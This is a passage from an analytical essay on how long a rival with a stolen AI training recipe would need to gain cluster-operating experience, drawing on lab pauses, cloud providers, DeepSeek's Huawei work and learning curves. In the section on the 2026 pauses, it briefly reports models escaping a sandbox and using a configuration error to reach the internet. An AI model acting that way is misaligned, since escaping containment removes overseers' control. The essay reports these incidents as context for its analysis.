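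OpenAI could still pre-train after the gap. GPT-5.5 came out a few months after Chen's remark and scored well on tests of coding and computer use, which is some evidence against a severe loss. But OpenAI has not said how many people worked on the run or how often it stopped, so outsiders could easily miss a loss of a third or so when the product is good.

### The pauses of 2026

A laboratory may stop training because it is performing poorly, which makes it hard to tell whether a gap in training causes poor performance. The pauses of 2026 look more useful for testing this, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training for safety reasons.

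Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning meant for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

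OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These pauses were much too short to reveal forgetting at any plausible rate. In 11 days, a laboratory with a λ of 0.96 would lose 1.5 percent of its experience, which would add about 1 percent to the effort of its next job. Day-to-day variation in hardware failures would hide a change that small.

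OpenAI's engineers also kept working during the pause. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found flaws in outside software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. The engineers who fixed these may have known their systems better after the pause than before it. The aircraft factories where supervisors kept building planes during strikes were in a similar position, and their costs soon returned to normal.

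If OpenAI's jobs did run less smoothly in October, new security restrictions could be the cause rather than forgetting. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company tightened security and barred internet access before it resumed training, which can slow engineers down even if they have forgotten nothing. Neither company has published failure rates or repair times from before and after its pause.

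### What code and constant practice preserve

A laboratory can preserve a lesson by turning it into a test, whereas a shipyard had no way to store a welder's skill and could lose it for good. After finding the torch.sum bug, for example, OpenAI's engineers could have written a short program that adds up numbers in the way that used to fail. If a later update brought the bug back, an engineer who had never heard of it would find out within minutes.

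The best evidence that this works is the OpenAI team member's estimate, two years after GPT-4's release, that five to ten people could retrain it. If OpenAI had forgotten as fast as the 1990 shipyard study implies, it would have kept about a thousandth of what it learned from the original run, but instead the job had become much easier. Contrary Research, an investor's research page and a weak source, also says OpenAI's early tools let researchers run large experiments without rewriting code.

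Some lessons are hard to store this way. Nobody can afford to test every change on 100,000 GPUs, so tests are most likely to miss the faults that appear only at full scale. Code can also stay in use after people have forgotten why it was written. An engineer who doesn't know why a restart rule waits exactly ten minutes may delete it as clutter, or be afraid to touch it after the hardware has changed.

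Laboratories also stay in practice on smaller jobs. Epoch AI estimates, from projections reported by The Information, that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even if the GPT-4.5 run cost $500 million, the 2025 total would have paid for 18 such runs. OpenAI's operators must have replaced more broken GPUs in the year of the gap than in the year before.

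The skills that could fade in such a year are those used only in huge runs, such as deciding whether to abandon one. A laboratory's λ may therefore be close to 1 for routine repairs and much lower for these rare decisions.

### Records that would settle it

Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba have published figures on failures, but none has used its records to estimate λ. Using an estimate from Lockheed instead would be a mistake, because its workers assembled planes largely by hand.

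To estimate λ, a laboratory would need a log of its large runs over several years, recording each run's dates, number and type of GPUs, software version, and the staff hours spent on each failure. It would also need to know who dealt with each failure and which earlier runs they had worked on, to separate the effect of departures from the effect of time. To keep obsolescence out of the estimate, it should compare repairs of the same kind of fault on the same kind of chip.

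The learning rate for repairs would have to come from the same log, as it did in Benkard's study of Lockheed. The log would also have to include breaks of different lengths. Benkard could detect forgetting because Lockheed's orders were erratic. Steady military production could hide it, and so could training at a constant pace. OpenAI's records from before and after the gap that ended with GPT-5.5 would probably be more informative than those from any of the 2026 pauses.

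## Getting operating experience from cloud providers, hardware vendors and AI systems

A laboratory that has never run a large cluster can rent one from a company that specializes in running them. Under premise 3 of the case for a barrier, a rival cannot soon buy or automate the skill it lacks, so renting would not help much. That premise is already doubtful for broken machines, which cloud providers replace as part of a standard service. It is more plausible for faults in the model itself, and for a rival that has to train on unfamiliar chips.

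### What a managed cluster includes

When a customer rents a managed cluster, the provider supplies the GPUs, network and storage and keeps them running. It tests the machines, keeps replacements ready, watches for faults and usually has engineers on call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one such service, SageMaker HyperPod.

According to AWS's *Suggested resilience configurations*, customers can have every new machine stress-tested for about two hours when it joins the cluster. One of the tests described in AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod cluster resiliency* runs the machine's CPU at full load to see whether it fails. If a machine fails the tests, AWS isolates it, replaces it and tests the replacement.

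Once training starts, software on each machine checks for problems such as an unresponsive GPU or errors on the links between GPUs. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod announces health monitoring agent support for Slurm clusters* (2025) says that the software marks a faulty machine and reboots or replaces it. The service then restarts the job from the last saved checkpoint. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports on-demand deep health checks* (2026), customers can also request the stress tests for machines already in the cluster, and those machines do no other work until they pass.

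AWS says all this keeps jobs running "without requiring manual intervention". AWS is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible for most failures, since Meta's automation handled all but three of the 419 unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run.

The customer still has to decide whether to pay for spare machines that have already passed the tests. Without them, on a cluster that fails about every three hours, as Llama 3's did, waiting two hours to test each replacement would leave the other machines idle almost 40 percent of the time. The customer also decides how often to save checkpoints, and whether the software may replace machines by itself or only label them. AWS's *Automatic node recovery* advises against only labeling them. A newcomer could make all of these choices badly on its first run, though reading the manual could be enough to get most of them right.

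### How much providers differ

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* independently compares companies that rent out GPUs. For the second edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 providers and surveyed more than 140 customers. Only six providers reached the top two tiers, according to Fluidstack, which advertises its own Gold rating. CoreWeave, another provider, quotes SemiAnalysis' chief analyst praising its checks for unstable network links and silent data corruption. Both companies' statements are advertisements, although the judgments in them come from an outside firm.

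*How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) examines what downtime costs the customer. Its main result, according to a second-hand summary, bayesiansapien's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), is that two providers charging the same price per GPU-hour can differ by 6 to 21 percent in the useful work they deliver. Time lost to breakdowns, debugging and slow storage doesn't appear on the bill. If the better provider's cluster would finish a run in 100 days, one that delivers 6 to 21 percent less would need 106 to 127 days.

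A rival that chooses a poor provider could therefore lose one to four weeks, which is at least as much time as Meta and ByteDance appear to have gained from better operation on clusters of 10,000 to 30,000 GPUs. The rival can avoid much of that loss by consulting a published ranking, provided a good provider has machines free and will accept it as a customer. But because the ratings only compare providers, they can't show how much worse a first-time customer would do than a veteran on the same cluster, which is what matters for premise 3.

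### Faults that stay with the customer

A provider can promise working machines, but not that the model on them is learning properly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, says that the loss kept jumping during training and that going back to an earlier checkpoint only helped for a while. No cloud service would have fixed this. An automatic restart does much the same thing as going back to a checkpoint, so it would have worked no better.

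V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the engineers noticed that the jumps came with extreme values in its expert layers. The routing step, which chooses the experts for each piece of text, seemed to make these values worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights kept training stable but slowed it by about 20 percent, which would have added 18 days to a 90-day run. Their software therefore switched this method on only after a jump and switched it off later. The engineers also capped certain intermediate values at 10. They say they don't fully understand why either remedy works.

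A cloud provider's engineers would have struggled to find these two remedies, because they don't know the customer's model and have no reason to experiment on it. But DeepSeek has published both, so a newcomer training a similar model can copy them. A stolen recipe would presumably include the incumbent's equivalents. But the thief can't get a remedy for the next instability from either the recipe or the provider, and that instability may appear when the thief changes something to suit its own cluster.

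The customer also has to deal with faults in the training data. Hardware tests would not detect a file that repeats the same page a million times, for example. Sometimes it is unclear who should fix a fault, such as when the loss becomes "not a number", the value a computer gives for an impossible calculation. A provider could test the machines, as ByteDance does according to Wan and colleagues, but if every machine passed, the customer would have to look for the error in its own code.

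The customer must also decide whether to abandon a run that is going badly. At a hypothetical rent of $2 per GPU-hour, stopping 16,384 GPUs for a day to investigate costs about $790,000, while letting a spoiled run continue for two weeks wastes $11 million. The provider collects the rent either way. Its staff may have seen many customers' jobs fail, but they probably know little about whether the models those customers trained were any good.

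### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. This was closer help than most cloud customers get.

The Financial Times, citing three people, reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model, but that the company ran into "persistent technical issues" (quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the team couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running a finished model).

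It is unclear which problems stopped the run. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports general complaints about the chips, including instability and chip-to-chip links that were slower than Nvidia's. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said people considered Huawei's software inferior. Any of these problems could stop a large training run.

The failure seems to support premise 3, because DeepSeek had trained large models before and the chips' own maker was helping. But the story depends on three anonymous people, and the chips may not have been ready, in which case more experience would not have saved the run. Or Huawei's engineers may have understood the chips and DeepSeek's understood training, but neither group had done this kind of training on these chips. That would fit the partnership Shan and Patel (2026) describe in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They write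 that "neither can do this alone", since Huawei provides the hardware and its basic software, while DeepSeek provides the models and the engineering that makes the hardware useful for them.

A rival in DeepSeek's position cannot buy the experience it lacks from its hardware vendor, because the vendor doesn't have it yet. But many companies have trained large models on Nvidia's chips, and a newcomer can hire people who took part. The R2 attempt is therefore a poor guide to how a rival would fare if it had a recipe written for Nvidia's chips and enough of those chips to use it.

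### Huawei's chips since the failed run

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and sources disagree about how much of the training took place on Huawei's chips. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it used Huawei's Ascend processors to train the model. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training. Gizchina, a weaker source, says DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it used. Huawei had an incentive to claim as large a role as possible, so "some" is probably the safest reading. That could mean anything from a few experiments to a whole stage of training.

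In June, James (2026) reported the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had post-trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model (*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026) noted that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training, which is far more complex (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

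A technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), seems to describe the same project. It is useful evidence of how well a recipe works on unfamiliar hardware. The team began with an open-source training recipe, which worked but used only 11.67 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum speed. More than half of the chips' measured working time went on exchanging data. Some of the programs for V4's attention mechanism also left the fastest part of each chip waiting for data. After the engineers divided the work differently and rewrote many of the programs, training reached 34.22 percent of the maximum speed. Training that takes 90 days at the final speed would take 264 days at the initial speed.

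The institute published the report in July, about three months after DeepSeek released V4, so the tuning probably took no longer than that unless the team had an early copy of the model or reused work from older ones. A capable team can therefore remove a very large handicap in a few months. But post-training starts from a finished model, and doing it on about 1,000 chips doesn't show that the team could pre-train a new model on tens of thousands.

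Huawei and DeepSeek have since worked more closely together. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and use its suggestions in designing new chips. On 30 September, DeepSeek published versions of its software for Huawei's Ascend 950 family. Exame cautions that DeepSeek measured the performance of one of these tools on an experimental setup that engineers had tuned by hand, so the result doesn't show how well a complete training run would go.

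DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to industry sources quoted by a Chinese newspaper, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives 2027 as the likely year. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek already uses the chips to serve customers on a large scale, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* by Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Serving customers is easier than training because a fault in one machine need not stop thousands of others.

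If DeepSeek keeps to this plan, it will have taken about two years to get from the failed attempt to training a leading model on Huawei's chips. This shows that a vendor's engineers could not supply the necessary experience in a few months. But gaining that experience may not take two years, because DeepSeek spent some of the time waiting for better hardware. TrendForce reports that the Ascend 950DT, the version of the chip meant for training, was due only at the end of 2026.

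### Which providers a Chinese rival can hire

US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips a Chinese rival can buy. They also limit its access to Nvidia expertise, since a provider that can't get the chips can't offer a service for them. The Trump administration agreed in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, but The Straits Times reported in April that disagreements in both countries over the terms were holding up shipments.

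A rival that turns to Huawei may have trouble getting enough chips. TrendForce cites reports that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and that production capacity was the main bottleneck. The rival would also have to adapt a training recipe written for other hardware. Its training might start at a third of the speed it could eventually reach, as the Shenzhen team's did.

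A rival that used smuggled Nvidia chips could hardly ask Nvidia's engineers for help with a fault. Some reports allege that DeepSeek trained V4 on thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of this and that the idea "seems farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie.

Renting a cluster abroad could get around both problems. A ban on selling someone a chip does not automatically ban renting them time on it, so governments may need separate rules for cloud access. If the rules or weak enforcement allow it, the rival could use the same chips the incumbent wrote its recipe for, and the provider's staff would maintain them. Export controls would then protect the incumbent much less than they seem to.

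Renting abroad also carries risks for a thief. A training run on 16,000 GPUs is hard to hide from the company that owns them, and the stolen code would be on that company's machines. The provider could also end the contract partway through. If it did so on day 60 of a 90-day run, a thief that had copied the latest checkpoint home would keep two months of progress but would need another suitable cluster to finish. If the thief had only Huawei's chips, it would first have to adapt the code mid-run, which is harder than doing so at the start.

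None of these restrictions would stop a rival in the United States or an allied country from hiring a top-rated provider as easily as any other customer could. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for that rival than for a Chinese one.

### AI systems as operators

Any rival might also replace some of the missing skill with AI. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that diagnoses ordinary crashes, in which one fault can set off thousands of further error messages. The system first finds the original message. From that message and some of the surrounding text, for example 500 lines, a language model classifies the cause as the hardware, the training framework or the user's own code. If the model classifies it as a hardware fault, it also identifies the part that has probably failed, and the system starts an automatic recovery. This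 would have helped the Alibaba users whose crashes nearly all looked like the same communication error.

*SIGMA* (2025) describes a training system for early-life hardware, chips so new that operators have little experience of their faults. The system looks for machines that differ from the rest, as ByteDance's software does when a job hangs. Several AI agents gather evidence and work towards a diagnosis, which the engineers treat as a "high-confidence, but still unverified, hypothesis". AI agents also write new rules for detecting faults and check one another's work. Comparing machines requires no records of past failures, so a newcomer could use the method from its first day.

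*ARGUS* (2026) is a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. In early trials, AI agents reduced the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes, but engineers still have to confirm the cause of a fault. The agents use records of past faults, and a newcomer has fewer of these.

Saving minutes on each diagnosis makes little difference to a long run. If each of the three serious manual interventions in the Llama 3 run had needed 30 minutes of diagnosis, and AI had cut this to five, Meta would have saved 75 minutes in 54 days. Faults that take days to find, such as the two defective machines at ByteDance that engineers found only after repeated stress tests, waste much more time. An average measured in minutes is little evidence of whether AI can find such faults.

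AI may be more useful for tuning software to unfamiliar chips, which few engineers know how to do. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent that repeatedly measured a program's speed and adjusted its code. It made the main attention programs 9 to 24 percent faster, and two simpler programs about 3 and 12 times faster. The agent can't have produced the whole threefold gain in training speed, because communication between chips had taken up so much of the time. Still, a rival with such a tool would need fewer specialists in Huawei's software.

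It is less clear whether AI can judge a whole training run. Laboratories publish little about the runs they abandon, so a model trained on public text has probably learned little about when to stop one. A laboratory's count of how much of its research its models lead would not settle this, because the laboratory does the rating itself and people still supervise the models' work.

### When the incumbent has the same tools

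AI can shorten the rival's delay even if it helps the incumbent just as much. One benefit of experience is knowing which cause to check first. Suppose the incumbent's engineers usually find a fault on their third check and the rival's on their twelfth. If each check takes a day, the rival takes nine days longer. If an AI agent does each check in two hours, the gap shrinks to 18 hours, although the rival still needs four times as many checks. Quick checks would also have helped with OpenAI's torch.sum bug, which the engineers had considered the least likely explanation.

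AI agents can make up for a rival's lack of operating experience only when testing a guess takes little compute. Some faults appear only when the whole cluster is running, so the rival needs thousands of GPUs for hours to test each guess, including the wrong ones, however quickly an agent can read the code.

The incumbent will often have better AI than the rival. It can use its newest model before anyone else and have that model search the incumbent's incident logs. It can also refuse to sell the rival access, which leaves the rival with open-weight models or models it built itself. But an expert may gain less from AI advice than a beginner does, because the expert would have thought of most of it anyway.

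If AI also speeds up the incumbent's research, the stolen recipe goes out of date sooner. Suppose that without AI the rival would take six months to overcome its inexperience, and the recipe would stay useful for 24 months. The delay would use up a quarter of the recipe's useful life. If AI made both the rival's learning and the incumbent's research three times as fast, the delay would fall to two months and the useful life to eight. Premise 3 would look much weaker, because the rival would have automated most of what it lacked, but the delay would still use up a quarter of the recipe's useful life.

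AI also makes incident logs more useful to a thief. Engineers get limited use from years of logs when they have to find the right entry while a cluster stands idle, but an AI system can search all of them in minutes for a similar case. A rival that stole the logs as well as the recipe could then use much of what the incumbent's operators had learned without hiring any of them.

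## How long new and rebuilt laboratories have taken

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok 3 model topped a public ranking in February 2025. DeepSeek took 17 months from its founding to produce a model that it called comparable to leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Dates like these are the most direct evidence on premise 4, that a rival would need a long time to rebuild the experience it lacks, but they don't measure that delay. Both companies had to work out their own recipes, which a thief would not, and both started with experience that a thief might not have.

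### xAI and Colossus

According to the investment research firm Sacra, xAI's founding team included researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. Converge Digest reports that the company announced its formation on 12 July 2023. It presented its first model, Grok-1, in November. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) says that the model took four months to develop. Grok-1 scored 73 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4, released nearly eight months earlier, scored 86.4 percent.

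In its announcement, xAI wrote of coordinating "tens of thousands of GPUs for months on end" but later described jobs of that size as its next step, so it had probably not run one yet. Grok 2, its next main model, used only about 8,000 GPUs, according to R&D World. xAI also said its software detected and handled every type of GPU failure automatically. If that is even roughly true, a small team had automated routine repairs within eight months of the company's founding, though some of its members had presumably done similar work before.

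In 2024 xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, in a former factory in Memphis. Musk announced in early September that the cluster was online after 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). xAI had chosen the site only in June, so the 122 days apparently include some earlier planning. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and helped build the cluster, says that training began 19 days after the first rack of machines arrived. Musk had announced the start of training on 22 July, about six weeks before he said the cluster was online, so the first jobs may have used only part of it.

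xAI finished pre-training Grok 3 in early January 2025, according to Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, and released the model in mid-February. Seitz (2025), in *The AI Arms Race*, reports that it went straight to first place in a ranking based on users' votes. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its reasoning version scored 85 percent against 80 for OpenAI's o3-mini, the best competitor in the comparison that *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives.

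Junge says Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times as much computing as xAI's previous generation. OpenAI had a great deal of trouble with a step of about that size when it made GPT-4.5, but xAI finished pre-training five and a half months after it started training on Colossus. If the run needed three months, the length Epoch AI uses as an example, mistakes from inexperience delayed xAI by at most two and a half months. This limit is rough because xAI has not published the length of the run.

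xAI could have finished quickly without running the cluster well. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size. A company with twice as many chips as it needs can waste half their time and still finish on schedule, so plentiful hardware can hide a lack of skill. NVIDIA says the Colossus network achieved 95 percent data throughput, against 60 percent for standard Ethernet, but this vendor's claim covers only the network, not how often jobs crashed.

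### DeepSeek's years of practice

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, set up DeepSeek as a separate company in July 2023, and DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares V3 with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as both overall, though it scored lower on factual knowledge in English and slightly below Claude on software engineering.

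DeepSeek had more experience than its founding date suggests. High-Flyer built its first cluster in 2019 and started a larger one, Fire-Flyer 2, in 2021. V3 came three to four years after work on the second cluster began. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek's engineers thank their colleagues for "four years of design, construction, and operation" of Fire-Flyer 2, which by then had 10,000 GPUs. Not all of that time was practice for large language models, because the engineers designed the cluster mainly for much smaller models and added faster links between GPUs when they needed them for language models.

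They had still learned a lot about running a cluster. Their software saved a checkpoint every five minutes without delaying training, and each week it tested every machine, including every byte of GPU memory. The engineers had also found memory errors that the chips' own checks missed. Some made the loss shoot up, and others stopped a model from learning at all. They said that finding the root cause of a hardware failure was still "hard work".

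The V3 report says that pre-training was remarkably stable, with no "irrecoverable loss spikes" and no rollbacks. The loss may still have spiked and then recovered on its own. The run may also have restarted after a machine broke, since a rollback normally means going back to an earlier checkpoint because the model has started to learn badly.

V3 was also a much smaller job to run than Llama 3 or Grok 3, using 2,048 GPUs for about 54 days. The largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected stops in 54 days on eight times as many GPUs. At the same failure rate per GPU, V3 would have stopped about 52 times, or roughly once a day. V3's record is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek chose its settings well, but little evidence of whether the company could have kept a job on 16,000 GPUs running.

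Much of that stability seems to have come from preparation. The main parts of the architecture had already worked in DeepSeek's previous model, V2. Before training V3 mostly with FP8, a low-precision number format that speeds up the arithmetic, the engineers tested the format on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with a more precise format. Despite its experience with V3, DeepSeek later had unstable loss with V4, and its attempt to train on Huawei's chips reportedly failed.

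### Meta's restart and Inflection's exit

Meta already had money, chips and operating experience when it set up a new research laboratory in mid-2025 and abandoned Llama 4 Behemoth. About nine months later, on 8 April 2026, it released Muse Spark, the first model under the laboratory's new head, Alexandr Wang, as Axios reported. Muse Spark may not have been near the frontier at release, so catching up may have taken longer.

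Although people left its Llama team, Meta's restart gives a rough idea of how long a company that already knows how to run large clusters takes to build a new model.

Inflection AI is a less successful example. It started in 2022 with plenty of money and a DeepMind co-founder as chief executive. In xAI's comparison, its Inflection-1 model scored 35.4 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, against 67 percent for GPT-4. In March 2024 Inflection said its latest model approached the performance of GPT-4, which was by then a year old. Later that month Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build leading models.

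This looks more like a commercial failure than an operating one. Inflection had shown that it could train large models, but it needed either a much larger business or investors willing to pay for ever bigger training runs. A government-backed rival might not have to stop for that reason.

| Laboratory | Start | First large cluster | First model near the frontier | Months from start | Evidence that it was near |
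|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Colossus, 100,000 GPUs, September 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 | First place in a user ranking, and a higher GPQA score than o3-mini |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Fire-Flyer 2, begun in 2021 | V3, December 2024 | 17, or 36 to 47 from the cluster | Its own tests against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Meta, after its restart | Mid-2025 | Had about 100,000 GPUs already | Muse Spark, April 2026, if it was near | About 9 | Release date only |
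| Inflection | Early 2022 | About 5,000 GPUs, 2023 | None clearly, though it approached the year-old GPT-4 in March 2024 | About 24, to that model | Its own tests |

The number of months depends heavily on what counts as near the leading models. In August 2024, xAI said that Grok-2 was beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo in the same kind of user ranking that Grok 3 later topped. If that was near enough, xAI took 17 months instead of 23 and reached that point before it had Colossus. Seitz says that the leading models were becoming more alike in quality, so a small improvement could move a model up several places.

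These comparisons all use released models. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, so a newcomer that matches the best released model may still be most of a year behind the best model in existence.

### What would be different for a thief

The dates overstate the delay because they include research that a thief could skip. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from other companies' work. xAI's 23 months also include time spent raising money and building Colossus, which is not part of the delay.

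The founders' experience has the opposite effect. xAI could hire people from OpenAI and DeepMind, so its timeline is too short for a rival that cannot. DeepSeek's timeline is also too short if it starts in 2023, because its parent fund had been running clusters for about four years by then. Starting it in 2021 probably makes it too long, because the fund was not trying to build a leading language model for most of that time.

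Money also shortened xAI's path. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024, at about the time the 122 days began, and the maker of its chips helped it build the cluster. It has had chips to spare since then. In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX, which now owns xAI, stated that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and its successor, Colossus II. Inexperience may therefore have led xAI to waste computing in many cases where a rival with only just enough chips would have lost time.

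Public information helped the newcomers do without a stolen recipe. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months. If newcomers can learn this much from papers and products, stealing a recipe would save a rival less research time than it first seems, and the rival's timeline would be closer to the newcomers'.

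Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, makes these timelines harder to interpret. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If distillation brought a laboratory close to the leaders, its dates understate how long a beginner needs to follow a stolen recipe from start to finish. But a thief who only wants a capable model could also use distillation.

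These effects do not cancel out exactly. xAI took five and a half months from the start of training on Colossus to the end of pre-training. That is the closest comparison to a rival with a stolen recipe, because it includes little of the time spent raising money or building the cluster. But by then xAI had been training smaller models for about a year, and a rival without that practice would probably have a harder time.

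### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight developers provide a broader check, since many of them follow the leaders with fewer chips. Epoch AI compares open and closed models using an index that combines many benchmarks. In April 2026 it described the open models' lag as "constant-ish", although the gap in training compute had grown.

The lag measures what the models can do, not how well their developers run clusters. If inexperience were the open developers' main obstacle, the lag might shrink as they completed more runs. But the leaders were gaining experience too, and their growing compute advantage could have hidden any catching up. Distillation could have hidden a growing difference in operating skill, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks they target than on other tasks.

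The lag can also change without anyone getting better or worse at training. It would grow immediately if the best open developer stopped publishing its weights, and Meta and Alibaba have both moved towards keeping their best models closed. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may in fact be growing.

Still, the leaders have changed their methods several times, most notably when they began to build reasoning models. If established followers needed several years to learn to carry out each new method, open models should have fallen steadily further behind, but they have not. A delay of that length is therefore unlikely for a rival that already trains models regularly, though this is much weaker evidence about a complete beginner.

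### The range and the size of the sample

The newcomers took 17 to 24 months from founding to produce a model near the frontier or, in Inflection's case, a year behind it. Meta took about nine months from its restart. xAI took 23 months, and the 14-month difference is a rough estimate of how much longer a new company takes than an established one. Those 14 months include hiring, raising money and building Colossus, so inexperience in running clusters can explain only part of them. xAI's record on Colossus suggests that its first job at that scale added between zero and two and a half months.

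For a rival with experienced staff and plenty of chips, the cases are therefore consistent with a delay of between almost zero and a little over a year. If the recipe stayed useful for about 16 months, a two-month delay would use up an eighth of that time, while a 14-month delay would leave the rival only about two months. The dates are too imprecise to show which is closer to the truth. For a rival without experienced staff, the cases don't set an upper limit on the delay.

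Four companies are a very small sample. If xAI, DeepSeek and Meta count as three successes in three independent attempts, a success rate of only 37 percent would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The companies are also well known largely because they produced good models. A laboratory that spends two years on failed runs usually publishes nothing and may never announce that it tried. Even Inflection's effort is easy to date only because the company was prominent before it gave up.

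## Estimating the delay from learning-curve parameters

No AI laboratory has published the records needed to estimate how long inexperience would delay a thief. The estimate here uses factory figures to illustrate how such a delay arises and which facts it depends on most, and is not a forecast. If Benkard's figures for Lockheed applied to AI training, a rival that gained no operating experience from the theft would need almost ten months for a training run that takes the incumbent three.

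### Rebuilding the stock of experience

The calculation has four inputs. The learning rate and the monthly retention factor, λ, come from the learning-curve studies. The other two are s, the share of the incumbent's experience stock that the rival gains from the theft, and r, the rival's rate of practice divided by the incumbent's. If the incumbent usually has two large jobs running and the rival has one, r is 0.5.

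Assume the incumbent has practised at a constant pace for so long that it gains as much experience each month as it loses. After t months, what the rival got from the theft has shrunk to s × λ^t, and its own practice has added r × (1 − λ^t). Its share of the incumbent's stock is therefore

share = s × λ^t + r × (1 − λ^t)

If the rival practises as much as the incumbent and the theft conveys nothing, the share is 1 − λ^t. The table shows how many months the rival would take to reach various levels with Benkard's λ and with the much lower one from the 1990 shipyard study.

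| Monthly retention (λ) | Half the incumbent's stock | 90 percent of it | 90 percent, if the theft conveys half | All of it, with twice the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 17 | 56 | 39 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The rival catches up sooner when organizations forget faster, because the incumbent retains less experience for the rival to match. At a λ of 0.96, the incumbent's stock of experience equals 25 months of practice, but at 0.75 it equals only four, most of them recent.

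A rival that practises half as much as the incumbent can never build up more than half the incumbent's stock, because its maximum stock is half as large.

Assuming a steady stock probably overstates the incumbent's advantage, because laboratories have been running very large jobs for only a few years. At a λ of 0.96, two years of practice would have brought the incumbent to 62 percent of its ceiling. A rival that started at that point would have 62 percent of the incumbent's stock after 17 months, instead of the half it would have under the steady-stock assumption.

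Growth in the size of training runs matters even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the computing used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If experience depends on the total amount of computing an organization has done, most of the incumbent's experience comes from its recent runs. A rival that matched the incumbent's growing use of computing from now on would then have half as much experience as the incumbent in about four months, though few rivals could afford to do this.

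### From experience to cost and time

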